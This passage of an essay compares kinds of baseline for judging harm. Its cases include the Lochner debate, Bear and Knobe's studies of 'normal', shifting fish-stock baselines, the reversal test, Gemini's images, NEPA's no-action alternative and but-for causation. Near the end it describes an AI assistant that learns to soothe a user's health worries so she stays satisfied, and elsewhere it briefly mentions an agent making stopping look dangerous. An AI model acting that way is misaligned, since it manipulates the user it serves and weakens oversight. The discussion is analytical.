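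In his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy", the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that the justices' main mistake was their baseline. Critics had usually faulted them for overstepping their role. Sunstein thought the justices saw the market under the common law (the judge-made rules of property and contract) as part of nature. Against that baseline, a limit on working hours was an interference that the state had to justify, but the absence of a limit was not an act of the state.

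But an employer can insist on a 14-hour day partly because courts enforce his ownership of the bakery, much as Robert Hale said of factory owners. If that is right, a state that does not limit working hours has still chosen a set of rules, and one can ask whether those rules harm bakers.

The baseline here was the existing legal order with the legislature doing nothing, rather than what bakers commonly did. It was therefore a status quo baseline defined by inaction.

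Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, rejected three parts of Sunstein's history. According to Bernstein, the Court did not think the common law was part of nature, did not set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and did not abandon *Lochner* because it had discovered a mistake about baselines. By then Sunstein's account was widely accepted, including by four sitting justices.

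The Court's other decisions give Bernstein a good deal of support. In 1898 it had upheld a limit on miners' hours, accepting that mine owners and miners do not bargain as equals. It also consistently upheld laws that made employers pay for workplace injuries, and it let inheritance taxes stand. Judges determined to preserve the existing distribution of wealth would be unlikely to have made these decisions. Bernstein also traces the limit on bakers' hours to unionised bakers in large shops, who stood to gain if the law hampered their mostly immigrant competitors in small ones. Compared with the status quo, the limit would have hurt those immigrants.

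In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that his article was not a work of legal history and called Bernstein's a valuable addition. But he maintained that the Court used common law baselines to question legislation, and that this was closely connected with its narrow view of what states may regulate.

The conceptual point holds whichever side of the dispute is right, because rules of property and contract are law whether or not the justices recognized this in 1905. Some historians think the Court really objected to laws that took from one group to give to another. But that objection also depends on a baseline, since nobody can say what a law takes from a group without first deciding what belonged to it.

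If Bernstein is right, Sunstein loses only the evidence that a powerful court made this mistake for thirty years. But showing that freedom of contract is a legal choice doesn't show that it is a bad one. Several of the justices thought it served workers' interests, and someone who argues that openly is defending a norm-based baseline, which others can then dispute.

### What people mean by "normal"

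People who judge by common practice, such as judges, jurors and paid raters of chatbot answers, often rely on their own sense of what is normal. If that sense already excludes the worst of what is common, the third premise is less damaging.

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe compared the amounts people consider normal with those they consider average and ideal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the other two. Another 101 people judged whether particular amounts were large or small, and Bear and Knobe used their answers to estimate the point at which an amount starts to seem large.

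| | Average | Ideal | Normal | Starts to seem large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 | 3.83 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Middle-school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| Money cheated on taxes | $605 | $136 | $637 | $625 |

People's idea of the normal is a good deal better than what they think happens for television and exams, but there is no sign of this for bullying and tax evasion. The small differences between average and normal in those two rows mean little, because each figure comes from about 30 people. So the correction is unreliable, and it is missing for two wrongs that matter.

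The last column is more worrying, because deciding whether something is harmful often involves deciding whether there is a lot of it, and the threshold for a large amount was nearly always close to the average. Someone who thinks that about 35% of students cheat would not call 30% a large number. Bear and Knobe caution that the answers may have stayed close to the average because they only asked about amounts within 50% of it.

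In a last experiment, the researchers tested for cause and effect with an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths, each graded from A to F for how well it worked. The researchers varied both the average length and the length that got the best grades. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both the average length and the best-graded length affected their choice. A control group that adjusted the picture to show an average stagnar was not drawn towards the best-graded length, so people hadn't just misremembered what they saw.

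Bear and Knobe conclude that people have a single notion of normality that blends the usual with the good. Philosophers more often hold that the word "normal" has two meanings. Keller defended that view in *A new 'normal'* (2025) against a critic who saw no evidence of ambiguity. One of his tests is to apply both meanings to a single use of the word. "Alba and Cassie both own a bat" sounds like a joke if Alba's is for baseball and Cassie's is an animal. Keller hears the same clash in "denying the antecedent and proving by cases are both normal ways of reasoning", because the first is common but invalid and the second is valid but rare. He thinks the two meanings are related because regularities and rules are both patterns, the first that people tend to follow and the second that they ought to follow.

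If Keller is right, some people might take "normal" to mean usual and others might take it to mean acceptable, so a group's answers, taken together, could fall between the average and the ideal even if no individual blends the two. Wysocki (2024), in *Normality*, found that judgements of normality depend on both how frequent and how good people think something is, but raised a similar doubt about what the first two of his four experiments could show. The stagnar results are slight evidence that individuals do blend the two, because each participant gave one answer and 47% of those answers lay between the average and the ideal, compared with the third that Bear and Knobe expected by chance.

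Who is right makes little difference to the argument about harm. If people blend the typical and the acceptable, their baseline contains some common wrongs and leaves out others, and they can't easily say which. If "normal" is ambiguous, someone can show that a practice is normal in one sense and then argue as if it were normal in the other. A newspaper article by Bear and Knobe, in *Caught in the normalisation trap*, adds that people can keep the typical and the acceptable apart, but that doing so takes discipline and they usually don't.

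### A sea with fewer fish

What people count as usual also changes, and they may not notice. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists used the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline for measuring later losses, so they didn't count the losses that had come before.

To see how much this can conceal, suppose a sea starts with 1,000 tonnes of one kind of fish and loses 30% of what is left during each scientist's career.

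| Scientist | Stock at start of career | Stock at end | Loss the scientist reports | Loss since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 700 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 700 | 490 | 30% | 51% |
| Third | 490 | 343 | 30% | 66% |
| Fourth | 343 | 240 | 30% | 76% |

All four report the same moderate decline, and none of them measured incorrectly. The arithmetic is similar to that of the ratchet in AI releases, where a company or regulator adopts each new model as the reference. The difference is that this baseline moves whenever a scientist retires, without anyone deciding to change it.

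Older records, if they exist, can reveal harm that common practice hides, but someone must choose which date to use as the baseline. The sea before anyone fished in it is a sensible baseline for measuring the effects of fishing, though restoring it would be a poor target for a country that needs to eat fish.

Baselines can also shift for the better, as Diamantis hopes they will for robotaxis. People who grew up with smoke-free offices consider a smoky office harmful, although their grandparents thought it ordinary.

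### The case for starting from the status quo

Existing practice can contain information that nobody has written down, which is one reason to trust it. A village may leave a strip of good land beside its river unploughed for generations. The strip may keep a flood out of the houses once every forty years, and the custom then protects the villagers even if none of them remembers why it began. A newcomer who compares the custom with the best use of the land will conclude that the village loses several tonnes of grain a year, and may not notice the flood protection. Anyone who designs a better baseline from scratch has to discover such things in advance, and will miss some.

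People also make plans based on current practice. A bakery owner, for example, might take out a loan assuming that the bakery's ovens will stay lawful until the loan is repaid. If a court suddenly decides that a practice everyone accepted was harmful all along, it makes wrongdoers of people who had no warning. Even a change that nearly everyone agrees would be an improvement can be more trouble than it is worth, which may be why the United States has not gone metric.

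Finally, every alternative relies on a theory that people dispute. To say that a factory ought to discharge no more than 5 units, someone has to weigh fish against jobs. People who disagree about that can still agree on a survey of what factories discharge. A judge who gives up the common law as a baseline has to replace it with other entitlements, and the losing side can fairly ask why the judge's idea of justice should count for more than theirs.

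These reasons support caution about changing a practice better than they support calling it harmless. A custom contains useful information only if its failures could lead to changes in it, and the tug owners who did without radios show how long a trade can ignore a cheap precaution. People's reliance on a practice affects how fast it should change and who should pay for the change, but a practice can hurt some people while others rely on it, as slavery did when slaveholders built their plans on it.

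The argument from disagreement is harder to answer. Starting from current practice also takes a side, because it treats whatever people now do as acceptable for the purpose at hand. But it does let people who disagree about justice decide, say, which factory to inspect first. A ranking of the factories is enough for that decision, but not for deciding whether the river has too much waste in it.

### The reversal test

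In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a method for telling whether people defend the status quo because they have reasons or only because it is the status quo. They start from evidence that people tend to favour whatever they already have. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who had a very reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

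Another experiment shows that changing only the baseline can change people's choices. People had to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described as "400 people will die", 22% did. The outcomes are identical, but the baseline is everybody dying in the first wording and nobody dying in the second. For the same reason, credit card companies lobbied to have shops call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge".

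In the test, people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad, they need to explain why the present amount can't be improved on. Most quantities could take many values, and a small change either way would make things worse at only a few of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

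Bostrom and Ord wrote the test for a debate about raising human intelligence, but it applies to any quantity that varies continuously, such as factory waste. Suppose the factories on the river typically discharge 10 units each, and somebody proposes cutting this to 9. The owners reply that the cut would do more harm than good. Under the test, they must then say whether 11 would be better. If they say yes, they pass, because they aren't defending the status quo. If they say that 11 would also be worse, they have to explain why 10 is better than either.

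Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds of answer. A process that selects good values may have set the present one, as evolution probably did for the size of the human heart relative to the body. That answer won't help the owners, who settled on 10 by considering their own costs and not the effect on the fish. The change may also cost too much. If everyone became four inches taller, for instance, we would need new clothes, doors and cars and get little in return. The owners may have a case here if filters are expensive, but they would pay for a filter once and the river would benefit every year. Finally, a change may risk a disaster, though it is hard to imagine slightly cleaner water causing one.

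A second version, the double reversal test, deals better with the costs of change. Suppose a landslide upstream starts to add 6 units a year to the river, which already carries 26. The factories fit filters that remove 6 units a year, which keeps the river at 26. Ten years later the landslide has washed away, and the river will fall to 20 if the filters stay in. If removing them to bring the river back to 26 sounds absurd, then a river at 20 is better than a river at 26, and there was already a case for the filters before the landslide.

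The method works by creating a conflict between two kinds of status quo, the present amount and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. But in a case like this it leaves out the cost of buying the filters, because the owners have already paid for them by the time anyone considers removing them. An owner could consistently say that the filters are worth keeping but were never worth buying, though they could no longer say that 26 units was the right amount of waste.

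Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test needs modifying, that defenders of the status quo can meet its burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives a less definite answer for large changes, and that it deals only with consequences, so it can't tell us whether people downstream have a right to clean water, whatever that would cost.

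It does expose something odd about the fourth premise. Under a definition where 12 units are harmful and 10 are harmless, harm starts at the amount that factories happen to discharge. Being usual doesn't make 10 units any safer for the fish. Anyone who thinks that harm starts there has the same thing to explain as the owners do.

### When there is no usual way of working

The arguments above assume that there is an established practice, which is doubtful for systems that generate text and images. In *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024) borrow the phrase "baseline hell" from the legal scholar Rick Hills, who used it for disputes with no "intuitively obvious entitlements" to judge behaviour by.

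Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 responded to a request for a German soldier of 1943 with pictures that included a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi uniforms. Many critics blamed the system prompt, the instructions Google silently added to each user's request, for telling the model to show people of different races. They wanted Google to remove that instruction and let the model work neutrally.

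Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a model without the instruction isn't neutral either, because people chose its training data, its design and the raters who taught it what a good answer looks like. Such a model might draw white men almost every time it is asked for a picture of a doctor, although the medical profession is more varied. The instruction might bring the pictures closer to the real profession, or push them too far the other way. Critics who treat the model without the instruction as a natural baseline are making the mistake that Sunstein attributed to the *Lochner* court, which treated the common law that way.

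Some technologies have a plausible neutral baseline. An internet provider can pass on every packet of data without favouring any website, and a social network can show posts in the order people wrote them. People may have good reasons to depart from these baselines, for example to block spam, but they can say what they are departing from. A search engine can't be neutral, because its purpose is to put some pages ahead of others. A neutral baseline is even harder to define for a chatbot, which doesn't choose from a fixed set of pages.

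It is also hard to use what the user wants as the baseline, because a request may not reveal it. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may want a familiar stereotype or a realistic image. On political questions, a system could be balanced by giving liberal and conservative answers as often as the public would, by giving each user the kind of answer that user prefers, or by describing the range of reasonable views every time. People who want one of these may be angry to get another.

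Grimmelmann and colleagues are right that there is no neutral baseline for a general chatbot, but we can still measure the effect of a change without one. To find out what Google's instruction did, we can compare pictures made with and without it. The model without the instruction doesn't have to be ideal for this comparison. MASK also uses a model as its own baseline. These comparisons show what difference something made, but whether the difference was harmful depends on what the system was supposed to do.

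It is easier to say that an AI system has failed when its job is narrower. A history tutor that shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers has failed at teaching history, even if a pupil asked for the picture. Grimmelmann and colleagues therefore advise regulators to judge particular applications and to hold companies to the aims they have publicly adopted. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out such aims for a general chatbot. Critics can compare the chatbot with these stated aims, but OpenAI wrote them and can revise them.

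## Inaction, counterfactual and norm-based baselines compared on the same cases

The kinds of baseline are easiest to compare on the same facts. In an invented case, Marta uses an AI shopping assistant to order food and household goods, and the company that runs it earns a commission on each sale. She spends €55 a month on things she had not planned to buy when she started shopping.

| Compare Marta's €55 with | Unplanned spending | Excess |
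|---|---|---|
| what she spent before she had the assistant (starting state) | €40 | €15 |
| what she would spend now with no assistant (inaction) | €45 | €10 |
| what she would spend with a typical rival assistant (prevailing practice) | €70 | −€15 |
| what she would spend if the assistant disclosed everything relevant and put no pressure on her (norm) | €30 | €25 |

The company could truthfully advertise that Marta spends €15 less than she would with a typical rival, while a consumer group could point out that she spends €25 more than she would with an honest assistant.

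Marta can work out the €40 herself from old receipts and shopping lists. Comparing against that figure helps her notice that something has changed, but not find out why. Even without the assistant, €5 of the €15 increase would have occurred, perhaps because prices rose.

Nobody can observe what Marta would have spent this month without the assistant. The company could estimate an average for people like her by making some new users, chosen at random, wait a few months before they get it. If monthly amounts have a standard deviation of €60, an 80% chance of detecting a €10 difference at the usual 5% significance level takes

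2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / 10² ≈ 565

users in each group. A large company could do that easily, and Marta couldn't do it at all. The result is the best evidence of what the assistant adds to people's spending.

Such a trial also needs a definition of "without". If 40% of the waiting users install a rival assistant, their group will spend an average of 0.6 × €45 + 0.4 × €70 = €55, and the company's assistant will seem to add nothing to spending. That is the right answer for someone who wants to know what would happen if the company left the market, but if Marta is deciding whether to use an assistant at all, she needs a comparison with people who use none.

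Finding the €70 figure requires testing rival products. The figure is useful to Marta if she is going to use some assistant anyway, and to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first. It doesn't help decide whether €55 is too much. If every rival pushed its users up to €90, Marta's assistant would look €20 better without having changed.

To find the €30, someone must first write the rule and then test an assistant that follows it. People who disagree about whether "customers also bought" counts as pressure would build different versions and get different figures. The €30 is lower than the €45 because an assistant that put no pressure on Marta and told her everything relevant would also help her resist the shops' own advertising. Of the €25 excess, the assistant added €10, and the other €15 is what that help would have saved her. No experiment can settle whether the company owes her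 that help, just as none can settle whether Batman owed Robin the golf clubs.

All four figures measure spending rather than harm. Marta may be delighted with some of what she bought on impulse, so a default utility for her would have to represent how well off she is.

### Two meanings of "no action"

American environmental law has had to define inaction for real projects. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. From 1978, regulations required a detailed study to include a "no action" alternative. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), guidance from the White House body that wrote those regulations, gave the phrase two meanings. For a proposed project, it meant not building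 the project. For a new version of an existing plan, such as one for managing a forest, it meant continuing with the present plan. The council thought comparing a new plan with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise".

The two meanings can make the same proposal look different. Suppose 1,000 cattle graze a public valley that can feed only 600 without losing its grass, and a new plan would allow 800. Compared with present management, the plan removes 200 cattle and helps the grass. Compared with a valley where nobody grazes cattle, it adds 800. To see that 800 is still 200 too many, we need a standard for how much grazing the land can bear, which neither comparison provides. The guidance expected agencies to study both more and less intensive plans, but the benchmark was still present management.

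The manual of the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the federal land, gave the same two meanings. The department's later regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, left it to the official responsible for the study to decide which one suited the proposal.

The 1981 guidance also covered what other people would do. If refusing permission for a railway would lead to a new road and more lorries, the agency had to include the lorries in its no-action alternative. As under Circular A-4, the agency therefore had to forecast what would happen if it took no action. The same problem arises in the case where waiting users install a rival assistant.

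Most of these rules have been repealed or withdrawn since 2025. In January of that year President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the council's regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of those regulations, which had taken effect in April 2025. The council has also withdrawn the 1981 guidance, and agencies now follow their own procedures, some of which are handbooks rather than regulations.

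The statute still mentions a no-action alternative. Wording that Congress added in 2023 requires an agency, for a no-action alternative, to analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead with its proposal. Scarlett (2025) quotes this wording in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a memorandum to agencies from the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality. One could read it as applying only when an agency decides to include such an alternative. The council's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* repeats the requirement almost word for word and leaves agencies to judge which alternatives are feasible.

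The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that its new handbook encourages a no-action alternative but doesn't require one. The department made it optional after a commenter said an earlier version was unclear about whether the most detailed studies needed one. The department reasoned that a study would describe effects as changes to the "prevailing circumstances" with or without a no-action alternative.

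That could replace an inaction baseline with a starting-state one. In the river example, an official who treats last year's conditions as the prevailing circumstances will report that the factory adds 6 units instead of 8. The official could allow for the farm's cutback, but that would in effect be a no-action analysis.

According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), the Interior Department has also dropped its requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. The handbook lets officials consider other projects if this helps them decide, but they don't have to. Officials could therefore approve ten factories one at a time without considering their combined waste.

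### But for the wrong

Scarlett's memorandum also draws on a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a planned oil railway in Utah, under which an agency may not have to analyse an environmental effect even if it is foreseeable and would not have happened but for the agency's action. Damages law also starts from what would have happened "but for" some event, and sometimes departs from that baseline.

A court that awards compensation generally tries to put claimants where they would have been had the wrong not occurred, so the amount depends on which norm defines the wrong. If Marta's assistant had a legal duty to disclose everything relevant and avoid pressure, her loss is €55 − €30 = €25 a month. If the law instead forbids only false countdown clocks, and she would have spent €48 without them, her loss is €7 a month, although the assistant behaved the same way.

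If the test is applied strictly, a claimant recovers nothing for harm that would have happened anyway. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, an English case decided in 1981, a man injured his back at work through his employer's fault and lost half his earning capacity. Three years later, an unrelated spinal disease left him unable to work at all. The House of Lords, then the highest court, made the employer pay only for the period before the disease, because the disease would have ended his earnings anyway.

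The same court had reached the opposite result in *Baker v Willoughby* (1969). A careless driver injured a man's leg, and before the trial a robber shot the man in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. On a strict but-for test, the driver's liability would have ended with the shooting. But the robber would have owed compensation only for the loss of an already damaged leg, so nobody would have paid for the original injury from then on. The court held the driver liable as if the shooting had never happened.

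The judges in *Jobling* doubted the reasoning in *Baker*, but the results of the two cases suggest a workable distinction. The baseline includes illness, which the claimant would have faced anyway, but excludes other people's wrongs, because wrongdoers could otherwise use each other as excuses. Similarly, the Wisconsin court that dealt with the two fires held the railway that had started one of them liable for the whole loss, but suggested that it might have decided differently if lightning had started the other. On this approach, Marta's company couldn't reduce what it owes her by proving that a rival would have broken the same law.

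Often nobody knows whether a particular harm was coming anyway. Richens and colleagues use a formula for the "probability of necessity", which expresses the but-for test as a probability:

PN = P(Y_{X=F} = F | X = T, Y = T)

X is the suspected cause, Y is the outcome, and T and F stand for true and false. PN is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened.

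Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with the assistant overdraw their bank accounts in a year, compared with 12 of every 100 in a randomly chosen group without it. If the assistant never prevents an overdraft, it caused 8 of the 20, so the probability that it was necessary for any given overdraft (PN) is 8/20 = 0.4. Civil courts usually ask whether the wrong more likely than not caused the loss, which requires a probability above 0.5. If nothing distinguishes the 20 people, all of them would lose their claims, including the 8 whose overdrafts the assistant caused.

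Suppose that the assistant also warns people about bills, and that this prevents 3 of the 12 overdrafts that would have happened without it. It must then have caused 11 of the 20 overdrafts that did happen, so PN is 0.55. All 20 people win, including 9 who would have overdrawn anyway. The overdraft rates are the same in both versions, so a court that had only those rates couldn't tell which result was right.

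### The baselines side by side

| Baseline | What someone must know | Who decides | How to game it | Harms it misses | Repair of an existing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were before | Whoever picks the date | Start measuring after an unusually bad month | The loss of improvements already on the way | Welcome, but leaving the wrong alone counts as harmless |
| Inaction | What would have happened with no action at all | Whoever makes the forecast | Forecast a worse future without the product | Harm that was coming anyway, and help not given | As above |
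| Stepwise inaction | What would happen if the agent stopped now | Whoever defines a step | Make stopping dangerous, so that carrying on looks good | Damage left over from earlier steps | An agent can leave even its own earlier damage in place |
| Another specified action | What that action would have led to | Whoever names the action | Name a bad one | Harm that the named action would also have done | Failure to repair counts as harm if repair is the named action |
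| Prevailing practice | What others in the same position do | Whoever picks the comparison group | Pick careless rivals | Harm that everyone causes | Expected only if others usually do it |
| Norm | What the rule requires, and what following it would lead to | Lawmakers, courts, professions or the people affected | Lobby for a weak rule | Harm that the rule permits | Failure to repair counts as harm if there is a duty to repair |

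Suppose an earlier app tricked Marta into a €12 monthly subscription that she has forgotten about. Her new assistant can see the payments and says nothing. This silence does her no harm by a starting-state baseline, because she was already paying when the assistant arrived, or by an inaction baseline, because she would still be paying without it. It also does no harm by a prevailing-practice baseline if rival assistants don't mention forgotten subscriptions either. In that case, the silence counts as harm only if someone specifies telling her as the alternative, or if the assistant has a duty to tell her.

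The inaction baseline looks better in the table than it would in practice for some agents, because doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for a car on a highway. The norm-based baseline handles repair best, but only if someone has written a good norm.

### Ways of living with the choice

The least demanding proposal is to name the baseline in every claim. "The assistant adds €10 a month compared with having no assistant" is barely longer than "the assistant adds €10 a month", and it gives readers a baseline to dispute. The definition from Richens and colleagues requires this, since nobody can use it to calculate a harm without specifying a default action. The main objection is that naming a baseline doesn't justify it. The company's advertisement about typical rivals names its baseline clearly but is still a poor guide to whether Marta should use an assistant.

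Reporting results against several baselines makes that harder to get away with. In the United States, Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider measuring costs and benefits against more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice would significantly affect the estimates. In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality suggested that an agency proposing to protect part of a national forest as wilderness might compare protecting 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the forest. An agency also had to say which alternative was best for the environment, even if it chose another. That requirement seems particularly useful because it puts a norm-based comparison on the record without binding the agency to it.

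The objection to using several baselines is that their answers don't settle the decision. Three of Marta's four figures show an excess, but a majority shouldn't decide the matter, since the company could produce a tie by adding two more comparisons with careless rivals. Each extra baseline also takes work and space. Since 2023, American environmental impact statements have been limited to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, excluding citations and appendices. A sensible minimum might be one estimate of what the product itself changes and one comparison with what it ought to do. For Marta, these are €10 and €25.

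Another approach is to use different baselines for different purposes, as Wertheimer recommended for coercion. A regulator assigning blame can compare the company's conduct with the rule it should have followed. A court setting compensation can ask what Marta would have spent without the breach. Engineers designing an assistant need a target, and €30 is a better one than €45. An assistant trained to leave spending at €45 would have to reproduce the effects of the shops' advertising, and might undo savings it had already made, like the agent that put the vase back on the belt.

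In practice these purposes overlap. Compensation also deters companies, and people tend to take an award of damages as a finding of blame. The parties will therefore argue about which purpose a case serves, because the purpose determines the baseline. The company may also quote a figure from one setting in another, for example by telling a court that its engineers had met their design target. Even so, separate baselines are better than a single one for all three purposes, provided that someone decides which purpose applies before seeing the figures.

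The remaining proposal would let the people affected set the norm. The company could show users how the assistant works and ask them which of its methods they consider pressure. This would take the decision away from the party being judged, but users may approve of whatever they are used to. The reversal test can help detect this bias.

The main objection is that people's standards change, and the assistant may cause the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than nagging. She ends up truly satisfied, although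 the earlier Alice might have been horrified. If the assistant needed the approval of every self she might become, it would mostly do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. Marta's company could avoid part of the problem by asking its questions to people still waiting for the assistant, because the assistant has had no chance to influence them. But they have never used it, so they may not recognise the pressure from a description.

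Consulting people also doesn't mean letting them decide. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions on the repeal of its regulations, most of them form letters. None changed its conclusion that it lacked the authority to keep the regulations, which was a legal question that public opinion couldn't settle. A company that consults its users about pressure can't give that reason for ignoring them, but it still chooses the baseline itself unless it agrees in advance to follow their answer.
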